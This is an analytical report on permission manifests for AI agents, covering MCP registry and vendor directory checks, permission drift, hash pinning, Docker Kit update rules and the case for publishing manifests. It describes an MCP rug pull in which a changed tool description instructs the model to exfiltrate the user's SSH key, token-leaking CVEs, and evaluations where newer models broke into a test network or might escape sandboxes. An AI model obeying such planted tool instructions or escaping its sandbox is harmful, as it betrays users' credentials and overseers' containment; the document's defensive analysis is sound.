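Mozilla's *See No Evil* (2023) compared apps' labels with their privacy policies instead of their behavior. It covered 40 of the most popular apps in Google's store, half free and half paid, and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Google objected that a company's privacy policy covers all its products, while a label covers a single app. The objection is fair, because a policy can mention location data that a particular app never collects. But it doesn't apply to the 81% figure, which was based on what the apps did.

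The stores mostly left developers responsible for the accuracy of their labels. In January 2021, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported more than a dozen false or misleading Apple labels. Apple replied that it routinely audited labels and could reject an app's updates or remove the app. But Koch and colleagues concluded that Apple hadn't validated the labels during app approval. Google tells developers that they alone are responsible for complete and accurate answers. It also lets them display a badge for an independent security review, but warns that the review may not check whether their answers are accurate.

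Apple later added a machine-readable file, the privacy manifest, in which the makers of third-party libraries can declare what data their code collects. Since May 2024, Apple has refused new uploads that use certain system functions without giving an approved reason in this file. Apple can detect when the code uses one of these functions and the file gives no reason, but it is much harder for Apple to check whether a stated reason is true.

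### What the official MCP registry verifies

The official MCP registry mainly checks an entry's origin. Each entry says where to find a server and how to start it, but the code is stored elsewhere, for example on npm. To use the name `io.github.alice/weather-server`, a publisher must log in to GitHub as alice. To use a company's domain name, the publisher puts a public key in the domain's records or on its website and signs the login with the matching private key. The registry now requires anyone publishing under a GitHub organization's name to be an owner of that organization, because an ordinary member could otherwise overwrite its servers.

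The registry also checks that the publisher controls the software behind the entry. According to StackOne's guide for publishers, an npm package must contain the server's registry name, and a remote server's address must be on the verified domain. This stops a stranger from listing the upgrader's package under a different name. The check wouldn't reveal the upgrader's secret upload, because the registry doesn't read the code. Model Context Protocol leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries.

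The registry's moderation is also light. Model Context Protocol tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. When the registry opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) said that users would report bad servers and maintainers would then remove them. Programs can normally still retrieve a removed entry, which has the status "deleted", so a marketplace that ignores the status could keep listing it. At the end of November 2026, the registry was still in preview.

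### What Anthropic and OpenAI verify

The two companies check more for their directories, because their own products run the tools. Anthropic automatically scans each listed server, which it calls a connector, and by default lists it with a Community label. It may then select a connector for closer review, in which people test each tool, and label the connector Verified. Anthropic says this label "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools after the review.

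Anthropic selects connectors for closer review by how useful they are to Claude's users, not by how much access they have. A connector that reads a company's payroll but has few users may never get a closer review. Anthropic may limit these reviews partly because of their cost, since it charges nothing for a listing and so presumably pays for the reviews itself.

Annotations matter more in Claude than in most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues tested. Anthropic requires each tool to have a title and the applicable hint. Claude can run a tool marked read-only without asking each time, but always asks before running one marked destructive. The label does not change what the tool does. If a Community connector marked a tool that deletes files as read-only and the automatic scan missed it, Claude might run the tool without asking the user.

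Anthropic also requires tool descriptions to match what the tools do, and developers must supply a test account with sample data. A reviewer could use that account to call the upgrader's `push_branch` tool and confirm that a branch appears, but the response wouldn't show whether the publisher's server had also kept a copy of the repository.

OpenAI's directory lists plugins for ChatGPT and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the publisher must verify its identity as a person or business and submit test prompts with expected responses. OpenAI imports the tool definitions from the server, including their annotations, and may use automatic scans or manual reviews. Common reasons for rejection include failed test cases, personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, and annotations that don't match a tool's behavior. In *Clarification needed on rejection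 feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a rejection for mismatched annotations and for a developer name that differed from the verified one.

As in MCP, publishers have to annotate a tool for its most dangerous use, but OpenAI's directory defines `openWorldHint` more precisely by specifying what counts as "external". The hint can be false for a tool confined to one private account, even when another company hosts that account.

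Both companies also reject tools that do too many things. Anthropic doesn't accept a tool that can both read and write through a general request, and OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid a general tool that runs operations the publisher hasn't listed separately. A reviewer can then check each hint against one operation. Neither company allows tools that transfer money in its directory, so reviewers don't have to distinguish proper payments from theft.

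OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions again after publication. It removes deleted tools as soon as it detects them, and holds new or changed definitions until they pass automatic checks. But OpenAI stores only the definition. If the upgrader's publisher adds the secret upload to its server and leaves the definition of `push_branch` unchanged, the upload takes effect at once and the next scan won't detect it.

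| | Official MCP registry | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | GitHub account or domain, and control of the package | Contact details and control of the service's addresses | Verified person or business |
| Form | Schema for entries | Required title and hints for each tool | Three hints, each explicitly true or false |
| Behavior | No check of its own | Automatic scan; people test each tool for the Verified label | Test cases, with automatic or manual review |
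| Need | No rule | Tools may collect only the data they need | Plugins may request only the permissions they need |

OpenAI's rule in the last row comes closest to least privilege, but the company doesn't describe how it tests for unnecessary permissions. The behavior checks can show that a tool did what its definition says during the review. They don't ensure containment, because neither company controls a server that the developer runs.

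### Conformance tests for Docker Kits

According to Bisi, Docker's Kit specification comes with two sets of tests. One, run with the command `kit-tck validate`, checks a Kit. The other checks whether a runtime treats each type of request as the specification requires.

A Kit that passes is well formed. The command has no information about the agent's task, so it can't detect whether the Kit requests too much. The upgrader's publisher could list every GitHub address and all request methods, and the Kit would still pass.

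The runtime tests are more useful for containment. If a runtime accepts a network rule but doesn't apply it, as with the pending patterns in version 2, it should fail a test that tries a blocked connection. But the tests can cover only some cases, and a runtime that passes on the developer's machine may still have the wrong settings on the customer's.

Docker still controls the specification, so where the text is ambiguous, the tests may match what Docker's own software does. A runtime from another company would better test whether the same Kit gets the same access everywhere.

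## How a manifest and an agent's behaviour come apart over time

A check on a manifest applies to one version of the software on one day. Drift is a growing gap between a manifest, or an approval based on it, and what the software can now do. The publisher, the user, the host or the model supplier can cause it.

### Four kinds of drift

Suppose a user approves version 1.0 of the library upgrader in January. Any of these could happen by June:

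| Kind of drift | What changes | What happens with the library upgrader |
|---|---|---|
| Growing requests | Declared access $D$ | Version 1.4 also requests the user's calendar |
| Hidden changes | The code, a remote server or a dependency, while $D$ stays the same | A package that the upgrader uses starts copying the repository to a stranger |
| Leftover approvals | Needed access $N$ shrinks, while granted access $G$ stays the same | The upgrade finished in February, but the GitHub token still works |
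| Stronger model | The model, while $D$ and $G$ stay the same | The new model finds a hole in the sandbox that the old one never found |

Growing permission requests are the easiest to catch because a host only has to compare the old and new manifests. Catching an approval that is no longer needed requires a record of what the user approved and why. Hidden changes and stronger models do not alter the manifest, so comparing manifests cannot reveal them.

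### Apps that ask for more

The longest record of growing permission requests comes from Android. In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), Wei, Gomez and colleagues followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions. The apps tended to add permissions, and a rising share of them held permissions they didn't need. The number of permissions Android defined also rose, from 103 in 2009 to 165 in 2011. Most of the new ones covered new hardware features, so publishers could request more kinds of access but couldn't make their requests more precise.

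In *To Update or Not to Update*, Taylor and Martinovic (2017) took a snapshot of Google's app store every three months for two years. They estimated that more than 35,000 apps, a little under 2% of the store, added dangerous permissions each quarter. Free apps and popular apps were more likely to do so.

On Android, an update can still add normal permissions without a prompt. It can also add a dangerous permission without one if the user has already approved another in the same group. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android Apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov et al., 2020) examined 2.9 million app releases and found that more than 17% of apps had at some point gained a new dangerous permission that no user approved, and that the apps used over half of these permissions.

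Chrome is stricter about updates. When a new version of an extension needs a permission that triggers a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Permissions without a warning take effect silently. The rule is sensible, but it gives publishers an incentive, as Android once did, to request everything in the first version so that they never have to interrupt the user again.

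### The same manifest with different software

Neither rule has any effect if the publisher changes the code but not the manifest. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending unused tabs, had about two million users when its developer sold it in 2020. The buyer's version loaded code from an outside server, and Google removed the extension as malware in February 2021. An extension like this needs broad access to web pages for its legitimate function, so a new owner needs few, if any, new permissions to misuse it.

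Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020), in *You've Changed*, looked for this pattern in 922,684 versions of browser extensions. They started with extensions whose ratings changed abruptly, isolated the code that an update had added, and searched for similar additions elsewhere. They found 143 malicious extensions this way, which is few for such a large collection, but the method finds only extensions that resemble known cases.

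This has happened with at least one MCP server. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that later versions of postmark-mcp, an npm package for sending email, sent a hidden copy of every message to an address its developer controlled. The tool still sent email as described and needed no new permission.

An agent's behaviour can change even when its publisher changes nothing. GitHub Actions are reusable steps that developers build into automated jobs. In May 2026 a worm compromised two of them, and GitHub disabled both. A'râbi (2026) reports in *Docker Security Dispatch* that they became accessible again on September 16 with the malicious release tags still in place. About 15,000 repositories depended on one of them. Any job that still referred to a malicious tag could then have downloaded the code again, without anyone editing the job's file.

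The host can also change what a manifest means without the publisher editing it. In version 0.53.0 of its sandbox software, released on November 11, Docker made URL paths in network rules case-insensitive. A Kit with a rule that allowed `/Reports/**` now also allows `/reports/**`, which matters on any server where the two paths are different. Docker told users to review rules that relied on case.

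### The MCP rug pull

In a rug pull, a provider changes a tool for the worse after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (2025), which proposes stronger checks on tool definitions, applies the term to changes in what the tool does, what data it accesses or what permissions it needs.

With the upgrader's `push_branch` tool, it could go like this:

1. The server describes the tool as "Push a new branch to a repository". The user approves it, and the host saves the approval under the tool's name.
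2. A month later, the server returns a longer description for the same name. It tells the model to read the user's SSH key first and put the contents in the new branch.
3. The host passes the new description to the model. It doesn't prompt the user, because it already has an approval for `push_branch`.
4. If the model obeys and another tool can read the key, the key ends up on GitHub.

The weak point is step 3. According to *ETDI*, hosts typically don't fetch a tool's full definition again and compare it with the approved one before each call. The coding program Cursor had a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136. According to Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?*, Cursor asked the user to approve an entry in a configuration file once, then ran whatever command was stored under that entry each time the project opened.

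A changed description is the most visible kind of rug pull, but *MCP-38* also counts other changes, including a server that moves to an attacker's address and a series of small edits that each look harmless.

Rug pulls may still be rare. PolicyLayer, which sells protection against them, found no publicly named victim as of April 2026. It excluded postmark-mcp on the grounds that the package was already compromised when people installed it and that no definition changed after approval. That reading is narrow, since anyone who updated from an earlier version had the same experience as a rug-pull victim. A successful rug pull also produces no prompt, so it may well go unreported.

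### How often MCP servers change

Three studies from the summer of 2026 measured ordinary change, most of which is presumably honest maintenance:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of entries in the official MCP registry. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or address.
- Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers had some change to their entry and 3.3% had a new description.
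- *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at the tools themselves. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and dropped another 22.1%.

The first two figures are closer than they look because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers that had published only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers in the registry, the figure is about 21%, over a period of up to a year.

Kraishan calls a change "silent" if a server's description or destination changes but its identifiers stay the same, and found silent changes in 40.6% of the multi-version servers. Much of that could be harmless rewording. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name, which could mean that a company switched cloud providers or that an attacker took over the entry. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security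 finding. But only 56% of the scanner's findings were confirmed by a manual check, and larger projects may have both more edits and more findings.

The registry doesn't record the changes that matter most for a rug pull, which are changes to tool definitions. None of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the format has no field for one. Bharti's "description" is a summary of the whole server, at most 100 characters long, whereas the model receives a separate description of each tool from the running server. Of the three studies, only *MCPEvol-Bench* measured changes to tool definitions, and its 54.6% total counts new wording and new capabilities together.

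Bharti's data are still useful for planning checks. About three-quarters of the servers never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Because the same servers kept changing, the share that changed within a month was a third of the 36% predicted by multiplying up the daily rate. Similarly, the Android estimate of 35,000 apps per quarter probably can't be added up over the years.

A registry that rescanned just the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and it would miss new servers entirely. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes and rescanning all others regularly.

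### Pinning a tool by its hash

A host can notice a rug pull by storing a hash of each tool's definition, a short code that changes with any edit. Let $h_0$ be the hash of the definition that the user approved, and $d_t$ the definition that the server sends at time $t$. The host allows a call only if

$$\text{hash}(d_t) = h_0.$$

*mcpseal*, a free command-line program, does this for existing hosts. It starts each MCP server the user has configured, hashes every tool's name, description and input schema, and saves the hashes in a file that a team can store with its code. It then runs between the host and the server, and blocks a tool as soon as its description or schema changes. In the example above, the call to `push_branch` would fail at step 3.

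The three fields that *mcpseal* lists don't include annotations. If the hash leaves annotations out, a server could change `readOnlyHint` from false to true without breaking the pin, and some hosts would then stop asking the user about that tool.

A hash also can't distinguish an attack from a corrected spelling mistake. More than half of the initial tools in *MCPEvol-Bench* changed or disappeared, so a strict pin would eventually block many legitimate tools, and someone would have to read each new definition. Users who approve nearly every prompt will approve most of these too. A host can make the review easier by showing only the words that changed.

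The biggest limit of pinning is that the host can't hash a remote server's code, so the server could add a secret upload behind `push_branch` without changing the approved hash. OpenAI's scans of tool definitions have the same gap. On the user's own machine, by contrast, a digest can pin the server's package as well as its definitions, if the dependencies are also fixed.

*ProbeID* (2026) tested how reliably a server's version number indicates its tools' behavior. The study sent the same calls to tools on 16 MCP servers at intervals over 77 days and compared the responses with the first set. Seven tools gave different responses in every replay from day 22 onward, although every server still had the same recorded version. An unchanged version number is therefore weak evidence of unchanged behavior. The different responses don't prove that the code changed, since a search tool returns new results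 as the web changes.

On day 69, a file server listed different directories that it could access because of a change on the researchers' own machine, not on any server. A pin on the server would have stayed valid even though the server's reachable access $R$ had changed.

*ProbeID* proposes sending test calls to verify a tool before an agent uses it. In an experiment with simulated rug pulls on 16 tasks, these calls reduced corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The method usefully supplements pinning, but like other test runs, it fails against a server that behaves well only when tested.

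Convenient names can also leave an agent's version unpinned. Since version 0.51.0 of Docker's sandbox software, the names of built-in agents such as Claude and Codex have pointed to whichever published Kit has the tag "latest", so a user who types the same command in different months may start different Kits. To get the same Kit each time, the user has to specify a digest.

### The Kit update rule

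A pin blocks every change, which is more than most users want. Docker's Kit format allows a more selective check, which compares the access that two versions request. The Agentic AI Foundation's post on the specification describes the rule for runtimes that control updates. Suppose $W_v$ is the set of web requests that version $v$ allows and $X_v$ is the set it denies. Deny rules override allow rules, so for the network part of the Kit the host must grant

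$$K_v = W_v \setminus X_v.$$

Credentials, storage volumes and ports go on the same list. If $Q$ is the list that the user has already approved, the rule works like this:

1. Reduce the new version to $K_v$, everything that the host must grant.
2. Find $K_v \setminus Q$, the part that nobody has approved.
3. If this is empty, the update can go ahead without a prompt.
4. If it contains anything, stop the update and ask for approval.

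The reduction in step 1 is necessary because a Kit can gain access when its manifest gets shorter. In the GitHub Kit that Bisi reproduces, a deny rule blocks DELETE requests under `/repos/` that the allow list would otherwise permit. Suppose version 2 removes the deny rule and changes nothing else. Then $W_2 = W_1$ and $X_2$ is empty, so

$$K_2 \setminus K_1 = W_1 \cap X_1.$$

The Kit rule stops the update because the host would have to grant something new, namely DELETE requests under `/repos/`. One of these, `DELETE /repos/user/project`, deletes the whole repository if the token has sufficient permissions. Comparing only the allow lists or searching only for added lines would miss the change, since the allow lists are identical and the update adds no lines.

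The same reasoning gives the right answer for other edits:

| Edit in the new version | Effect on access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the deny rule | Adds DELETE requests under `/repos/` | Stop |
| Limit the deny rule to `/repos/user/**` | Adds DELETE requests for everyone else's repositories | Stop |
| Add a new host | Adds requests to that host | Stop |
| Add a line for GET requests to `api.github.com` | None, because the Kit could already send them | Apply |
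| Remove PATCH from the allowed methods | Removes the power to change settings | Apply |

Rules in real manifests contain patterns, and software can't always work out whether one complicated pattern covers everything another matches. When it can't, it should stop and ask for approval, which interrupts the user but avoids granting permissions by accident.

The approved list can go out of date. Suppose version 2 drops a permission and version 3 requests it again. If the runtime still compares against the list from version 1, it accepts version 3 without prompting the user, who may not have thought about the permission for a year. A safer runtime would remove permissions from the list whenever a new version drops them.

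The rule also covers only requests, so an update that adds malicious code but keeps the same requests satisfies $K_v \subseteq Q$ and can install immediately. A user who read every update might have caught the malicious code.

A recent flaw in Docker Sandboxes arose because the runtime skipped part of the comparison. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the software recorded the addresses to which the user had agreed to send a token, but didn't enforce them for third-party Kits. An attacker could publish a harmless Kit, wait for the user to approve it, then release an update that kept the same service but changed the address. The proxy would then send the real token to the attacker.

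Peyton Kennedy, who found the flaw, described it on November 30 in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*. Docker fixed it the same day in version 0.55.0, having introduced it in 0.43.0. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reported that the flaw affected credentials for 13 services and that the security logs didn't show that the proxy had added a token to the request. The attack works only if the user has approved the service before and then starts the modified Kit, but anyone who keeps a Kit up to date does this.

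### Approvals that outlive their purpose

Leftover approvals need no attacker and no update. Dupuis admits that he is worse at taking access back than at granting it. If a user grants $g_i$ for job $i$ and never revokes anything, then after $k$ jobs

$$G = g_1 \cup g_2 \cup \dots \cup g_k,$$

while the current job needs only $N_k$. Old approvals can also complete the lethal trifecta, for example if the user approved a private repository in March and an email tool in May.

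Android has dealt with part of this problem since version 11, released in 2020. If the user doesn't open an app for a few months, the system takes back its dangerous permissions, and the app has to ask again. Users can also allow access to the camera, microphone or location just once. But the reset depends on when the user last opened the app. An app that someone opens every day keeps its microphone permission even if it hasn't recorded anything for two years.

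Chrome has a similar reset for websites that the user no longer visits. Extensions generally keep their access until the user removes it, except for access through activeTab.

For agents, a host could check each permission separately and revoke any missing from the used access $U$ over, say, the last 90 days. The library upgrader would lose access to a repository it had finished with, even if it was still working in another. However, some necessary access is rarely used. An agent that files a yearly tax return would lose its access to the tax office between returns, and the user would have to approve it again each year, which seems reasonable for access this sensitive.

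Revoking access may not fully end it. Docker's software can let an agent use the user's Chrome browser. Turning this setting off blocks new connections, but the user must end existing browser sessions separately. Docker also fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-126330, in which an automatically assigned network port that the user had closed could apparently reopen when the sandbox restarted.

### A stronger model with the same access

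An agent's model can change while the code, manifest and approvals all stay the same. The best evidence that this matters comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Its designers hadn't planted any way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt to compromise the network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run:

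| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the newer models ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The institute hadn't seen models do this on its test networks before.

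The conditions favored the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The success rates therefore don't predict what would happen at a real company. The difference between the models is more informative, if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start.

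The change was more gradual in an older test. In a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, according to the AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

What an agent can reach therefore depends partly on the model. Let $R_m$ be what an agent can touch when it runs on model $m$. If the sandbox were perfect, $R_m \subseteq G$ would hold for every model. Real sandboxes and networks have flaws, and a stronger model can find more of them, so $R_m$ can grow while $D$ and $G$ stay the same. An operator who tested the upgrader's sandbox 300 times with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw no escape would have learned very little about whether GPT-6.2 Astra could escape.

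Upgrading to a stronger model can also let an agent do more with the same permissions, even if the upgrade breaks nothing. With read access to the same repository, the new model might find a password in an old commit that the previous model missed. It may also be better at resisting hidden instructions, so an upgrade doesn't necessarily make an agent more dangerous overall. But an attacker who does hijack the agent gains control of a more capable system.

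Pinning doesn't solve this, because most agents call a model on the vendor's servers, and the vendor can replace that model without changing the network address or a Kit's digest. The operator would need to know which model the agent uses and repeat the sandbox tests with the new model before letting the agent keep its approvals.

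## Whether vendors should publish what their agents need

A manifest can be wrong on the day a vendor releases it and out of date a month later, so it isn't obvious that vendors should have to publish one. The argument that they should has five premises:

1. Buyers can't otherwise learn what access an agent needs before they install it.
2. A shared vocabulary lets buyers' software act on the declaration.
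3. The declaration will be accurate, or something will enforce it.
4. Publication will change what people decide.
5. The benefits will exceed the costs.

### What buyers can find out now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of what vendors disclose. It covers 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information up to December 31, 2025, but didn't test what the agents do.

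They found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of the gaps were in the eight fields on safety:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Only about 8% of the fields outside safety were empty, so vendors do write documentation when they want to. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for only 9 of the 30 agents, and internal safety results for only 5. According to the AI Agent Index website, 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

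The Index records some information about access. Its entry for Claude Code lists the agent's "action space" as the file system, shell commands and MCP, and notes that the agent asks before it runs commands, edits files or reads outside its starting folder. However, the entry doesn't name any network hosts. The Index also has no field for a permission manifest, so it can't show how many of the 30 vendors publish one.

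A buyer can object that publication matters little because there are other ways to find out what an agent needs. Bisi found this out for Command Code, and the two researchers who wrote manifests by hand for AgentBound took about 20 minutes per server. A large company can also ask the vendor before signing a contract.

These methods take a lot of time when every buyer has to repeat them. If 1,000 customers each spend 20 minutes on the same agent, they spend 333 hours on a question the vendor could answer once. Checking would often take longer than 20 minutes, because 23 of the 30 agents in the Index are entirely closed source. A trial run also shows only the access the agent used during that run. So the first premise is too strong, but most buyers can't find out what an agent needs without a lot of work.

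### What software could do with a shared vocabulary

Suppose a company wants to buy an agent that upgrades software libraries, and its administrator has written down the access $L$ that any such agent may have. If vendors describe access in the same terms, a program can compute $D \setminus L$ for each product:

| Product | Declared access | Outside the company's limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
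| A | One repository, one documentation site | Nothing | Continue |
| B | One repository, any website | Other websites | Ask the administrator |
| C | All repositories, a shell | Other repositories, the shell | Reject |

All three vendors might write in their brochures that their product "works securely with your code", and no program could use that phrase to tell the products apart.

An early standard may lock in a poor vocabulary, because nobody wants to change what the words mean once thousands of publishers have written their manifests. Android's INTERNET permission still doesn't distinguish between servers, and MCP's annotations haven't changed despite several proposals.

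Version numbers, like those on Docker's request types, can solve part of this. If a later version splits "network" into named hosts, software can read an old "network" entry as a request for all hosts. This never understates what the old file requested, and it gives the publisher a reason to write a narrower request.

A standard may also favor large firms, which can afford to send people to committee meetings. The law firm Pillsbury advises financial institutions to engage early with US work on agent standards because the institutions may be able to shape those standards. A company that sells both an office suite and an agent would benefit from a vocabulary that lists the whole suite as one modest entry.

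Writing the file is a smaller worry, since a generator like AgentBound's can draft it very cheaply. A good standard might even help a small vendor, because buyers who have never heard of the company could still see that its agent needs access to one repository while a famous competitor's agent needs access to all of them. This depends on who decides what counts as one entry, so the process for changing the vocabulary matters more than its first version.

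### Agents that request everything

Publishers often get unenforced declarations wrong, so for most of them the third premise holds only if something enforces the manifest.

On the customer's own machine, a sandbox can do this. An agent on the vendor's servers is harder to confine, but the services it contacts can still limit its credentials. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends tightly limited tokens for agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to the widely used OAuth standard. They let a program specify in detail what it wants a token to cover. With made-up values, the library upgrader's request could be:

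```json
{ "authorization_details": [
  { "type": "code_repository",
    "identifier": "user/project",
    "actions": ["read", "push_new_branch", "open_pull_request"] } ] }
```

The vendor could publish the type and the actions in its manifest, and the user would fill in the repository. If GitHub accepted such a request, the token it issued could rule out changes to the main branch, which the user's token in the running example couldn't do. The customer wouldn't need to trust the vendor's servers to respect the limit.

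Even with enforcement, though, the vendor of a general-purpose agent can request access to everything. Its manifest would then be accurate and a sandbox could enforce it perfectly, but it would protect nobody. This objection is serious because the most popular agents are general-purpose, and the Index included only agents of that kind.

A vendor could answer it by declaring access separately for each feature, as Chrome extensions do with optional permissions. Let $D_0$ be the access that the agent always needs and $D_f$ the extra access for feature $f$. A customer who turns on the set of features $F$ then has to consider only

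$$D_F = D_0 \cup \bigcup_{f \in F} D_f.$$

An assistant might need the user's mailbox for email, a repository and a shell for coding, and a payment card for shopping. A law firm that wants only the email feature could refuse the shell and the card. The mailbox by itself still completes the lethal trifecta, but the firm would at least know which feature creates that risk.

Publishing a manifest doesn't work for an agent whose main feature is writing and running whatever code the task requires. The vendor can list little more than "a shell". This entry is useful because it shows buyers they need a good sandbox, but the vendor could tell them that in one sentence of the documentation.

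### Who reads permission lists

Publishing a list of what an agent needs changes nothing if nobody reads it, and there is little evidence that ordinary users do. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. At the time, Android showed an app's full list of permissions just before installation.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People often exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched participants install a coupon app on their own phones. Of the 24 people whose attention they could classify, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 didn't look but knew about them, and 10 didn't know the list existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read the permissions but had stopped.

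Understanding was worse, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answering all three questions about what a permission allows. Only 12 of 109 people answered the question about internet access correctly. Android displayed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

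To be scored correct, a respondent had to choose every correct option and no wrong ones. 53% of answers contained at least one correct option, but partial understanding isn't enough to judge an agent's manifest, which is usually more complicated than a phone app's.

Run-time prompts seem to work somewhat better. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs Using In-Context Surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after they answered a prompt. They accepted 84% of requests, and refused the microphone most often (23%) and the calendar least often (10%). A main reason for accepting or refusing was whether they expected the app to need the permission.

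This suggests that people make some use of well-timed prompts. Participants also said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. But the researchers questioned them about their decisions, which may have made them more careful than usual. An agent can also ask for permission far more often than a phone app. NIST warns of "consent fatigue" and compares it to an attack in which someone sends a victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one.

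So the fourth premise is probably false for most people who install an agent for themselves. Publication could still be useful, because a few careful readers can help everyone else. Six of the 25 laboratory participants had learned about permissions from user reviews or news articles, and Felt and colleagues suggested that the attentive minority, about 20% of participants, could protect others this way.

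Suppose 20% of an agent's users read its manifest carefully and 1% of those post a warning when something is wrong. Each user then has a 0.2% chance of posting one, and the chance that at least one of $n$ users does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^n.$$

For 1,000 users this is about 86%, but for 50 users it is only about 10%. The 1% is a guess, and the calculation assumes that users decide independently, but it shows why public review works better for a popular agent than for a specialized one with a few dozen customers.

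Administrators are probably a better audience, because one administrator's decision can cover thousands of employees and checking software may be part of the job. However, no study comparable to the Android ones seems to have measured how well administrators understand permission lists. An administrator who has to approve 200 agents on a short deadline may read no more carefully than anyone else.

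Programs don't get tired, and there is good evidence that they can change what publishers do. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) described a system Google built for its app store that warned developers when their app requested a permission few similar apps requested. Developers removed permissions from 59% of the apps that received a warning. Some would presumably have done so anyway, but this is a much larger effect than anyone has found from showing lists to users.

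The system needed thousands of manifests in one vocabulary before it could identify unusual requests. An equivalent for agents could compare all products that upgrade libraries and warn a vendor if only its agent requests access to the user's calendar. This would work even if no customers read the manifests.

### Attackers, false comfort and costs

A public manifest may help attackers. Someone who wants to steal email could search for agents that can both read web pages and send messages, then plant instructions where those agents will find them. A defender would run the same search to find dangerous combinations of capabilities.

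I don't think the risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to keep manifests secret. An attacker can install a popular agent and see what it does, but an ordinary buyer doesn't have the time or skill to do that. The vendor also publishes only the declared access $D$. The access $G$ that a particular customer granted, the names of that customer's repositories and the limits it set can stay private. If an agent has only a few customers in a sensitive industry, the vendor could give the manifest only to them.

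False comfort is a bigger problem. A customer who reads a short list may turn off prompts or skip a sandbox, and would then be worse off than with no manifest. To see how much this matters, let $w$ be the vendor's time to write and maintain the manifest, $s$ the time it saves each of $n$ customers, and $r$ the time each spends reading it. Let $x$ be the average extra harm per customer from misplaced trust, minus the harm that the manifest prevents, converted into the same units. Publication is worth its cost if

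$$n(s - r - x) > w.$$

Suppose $s$ is 20 minutes, $r$ is 5 minutes and $w$ is 8 hours. If $x$ is zero, the manifest saves more time than it takes once the vendor has more than 32 customers. If $x$ is 9 minutes, the vendor needs more than 80. If $x$ is 15 minutes or more, no number of customers is enough. Apart from the 20 minutes, these numbers are invented, but the result depends mostly on $x$, which nobody has measured.

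The sign of $x$ probably depends on whether the manifest is enforced. When a sandbox enforces it, customers can usually trust its limits, and $x$ is likely to be negative. When the manifest is only a hint, $x$ could easily be positive. A vendor can reduce the risk by marking each line with whatever enforces it, such as "the sandbox", "GitHub's token" or "nothing". A buyer who sees "nothing" next to the network line would have little reason to trust that limit.

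### How to get vendors to publish

Even if all five premises hold for an agent, its vendor may not publish. There are several ways to change that:

| Option | Who publishes | What follows a false manifest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Vendors who want to | Bad publicity, and perhaps a claim for deception | A vendor with something to hide can stay silent |
| Store rules | Everyone in the store | The store removes the product | Vendors can sell directly |
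| Procurement conditions | Suppliers of buyers who insist | The buyer can end the contract or claim damages | Small buyers can't insist |
| Statutory duty | Every vendor the law covers | Fines or a ban on sales | Slow to write and to correct |

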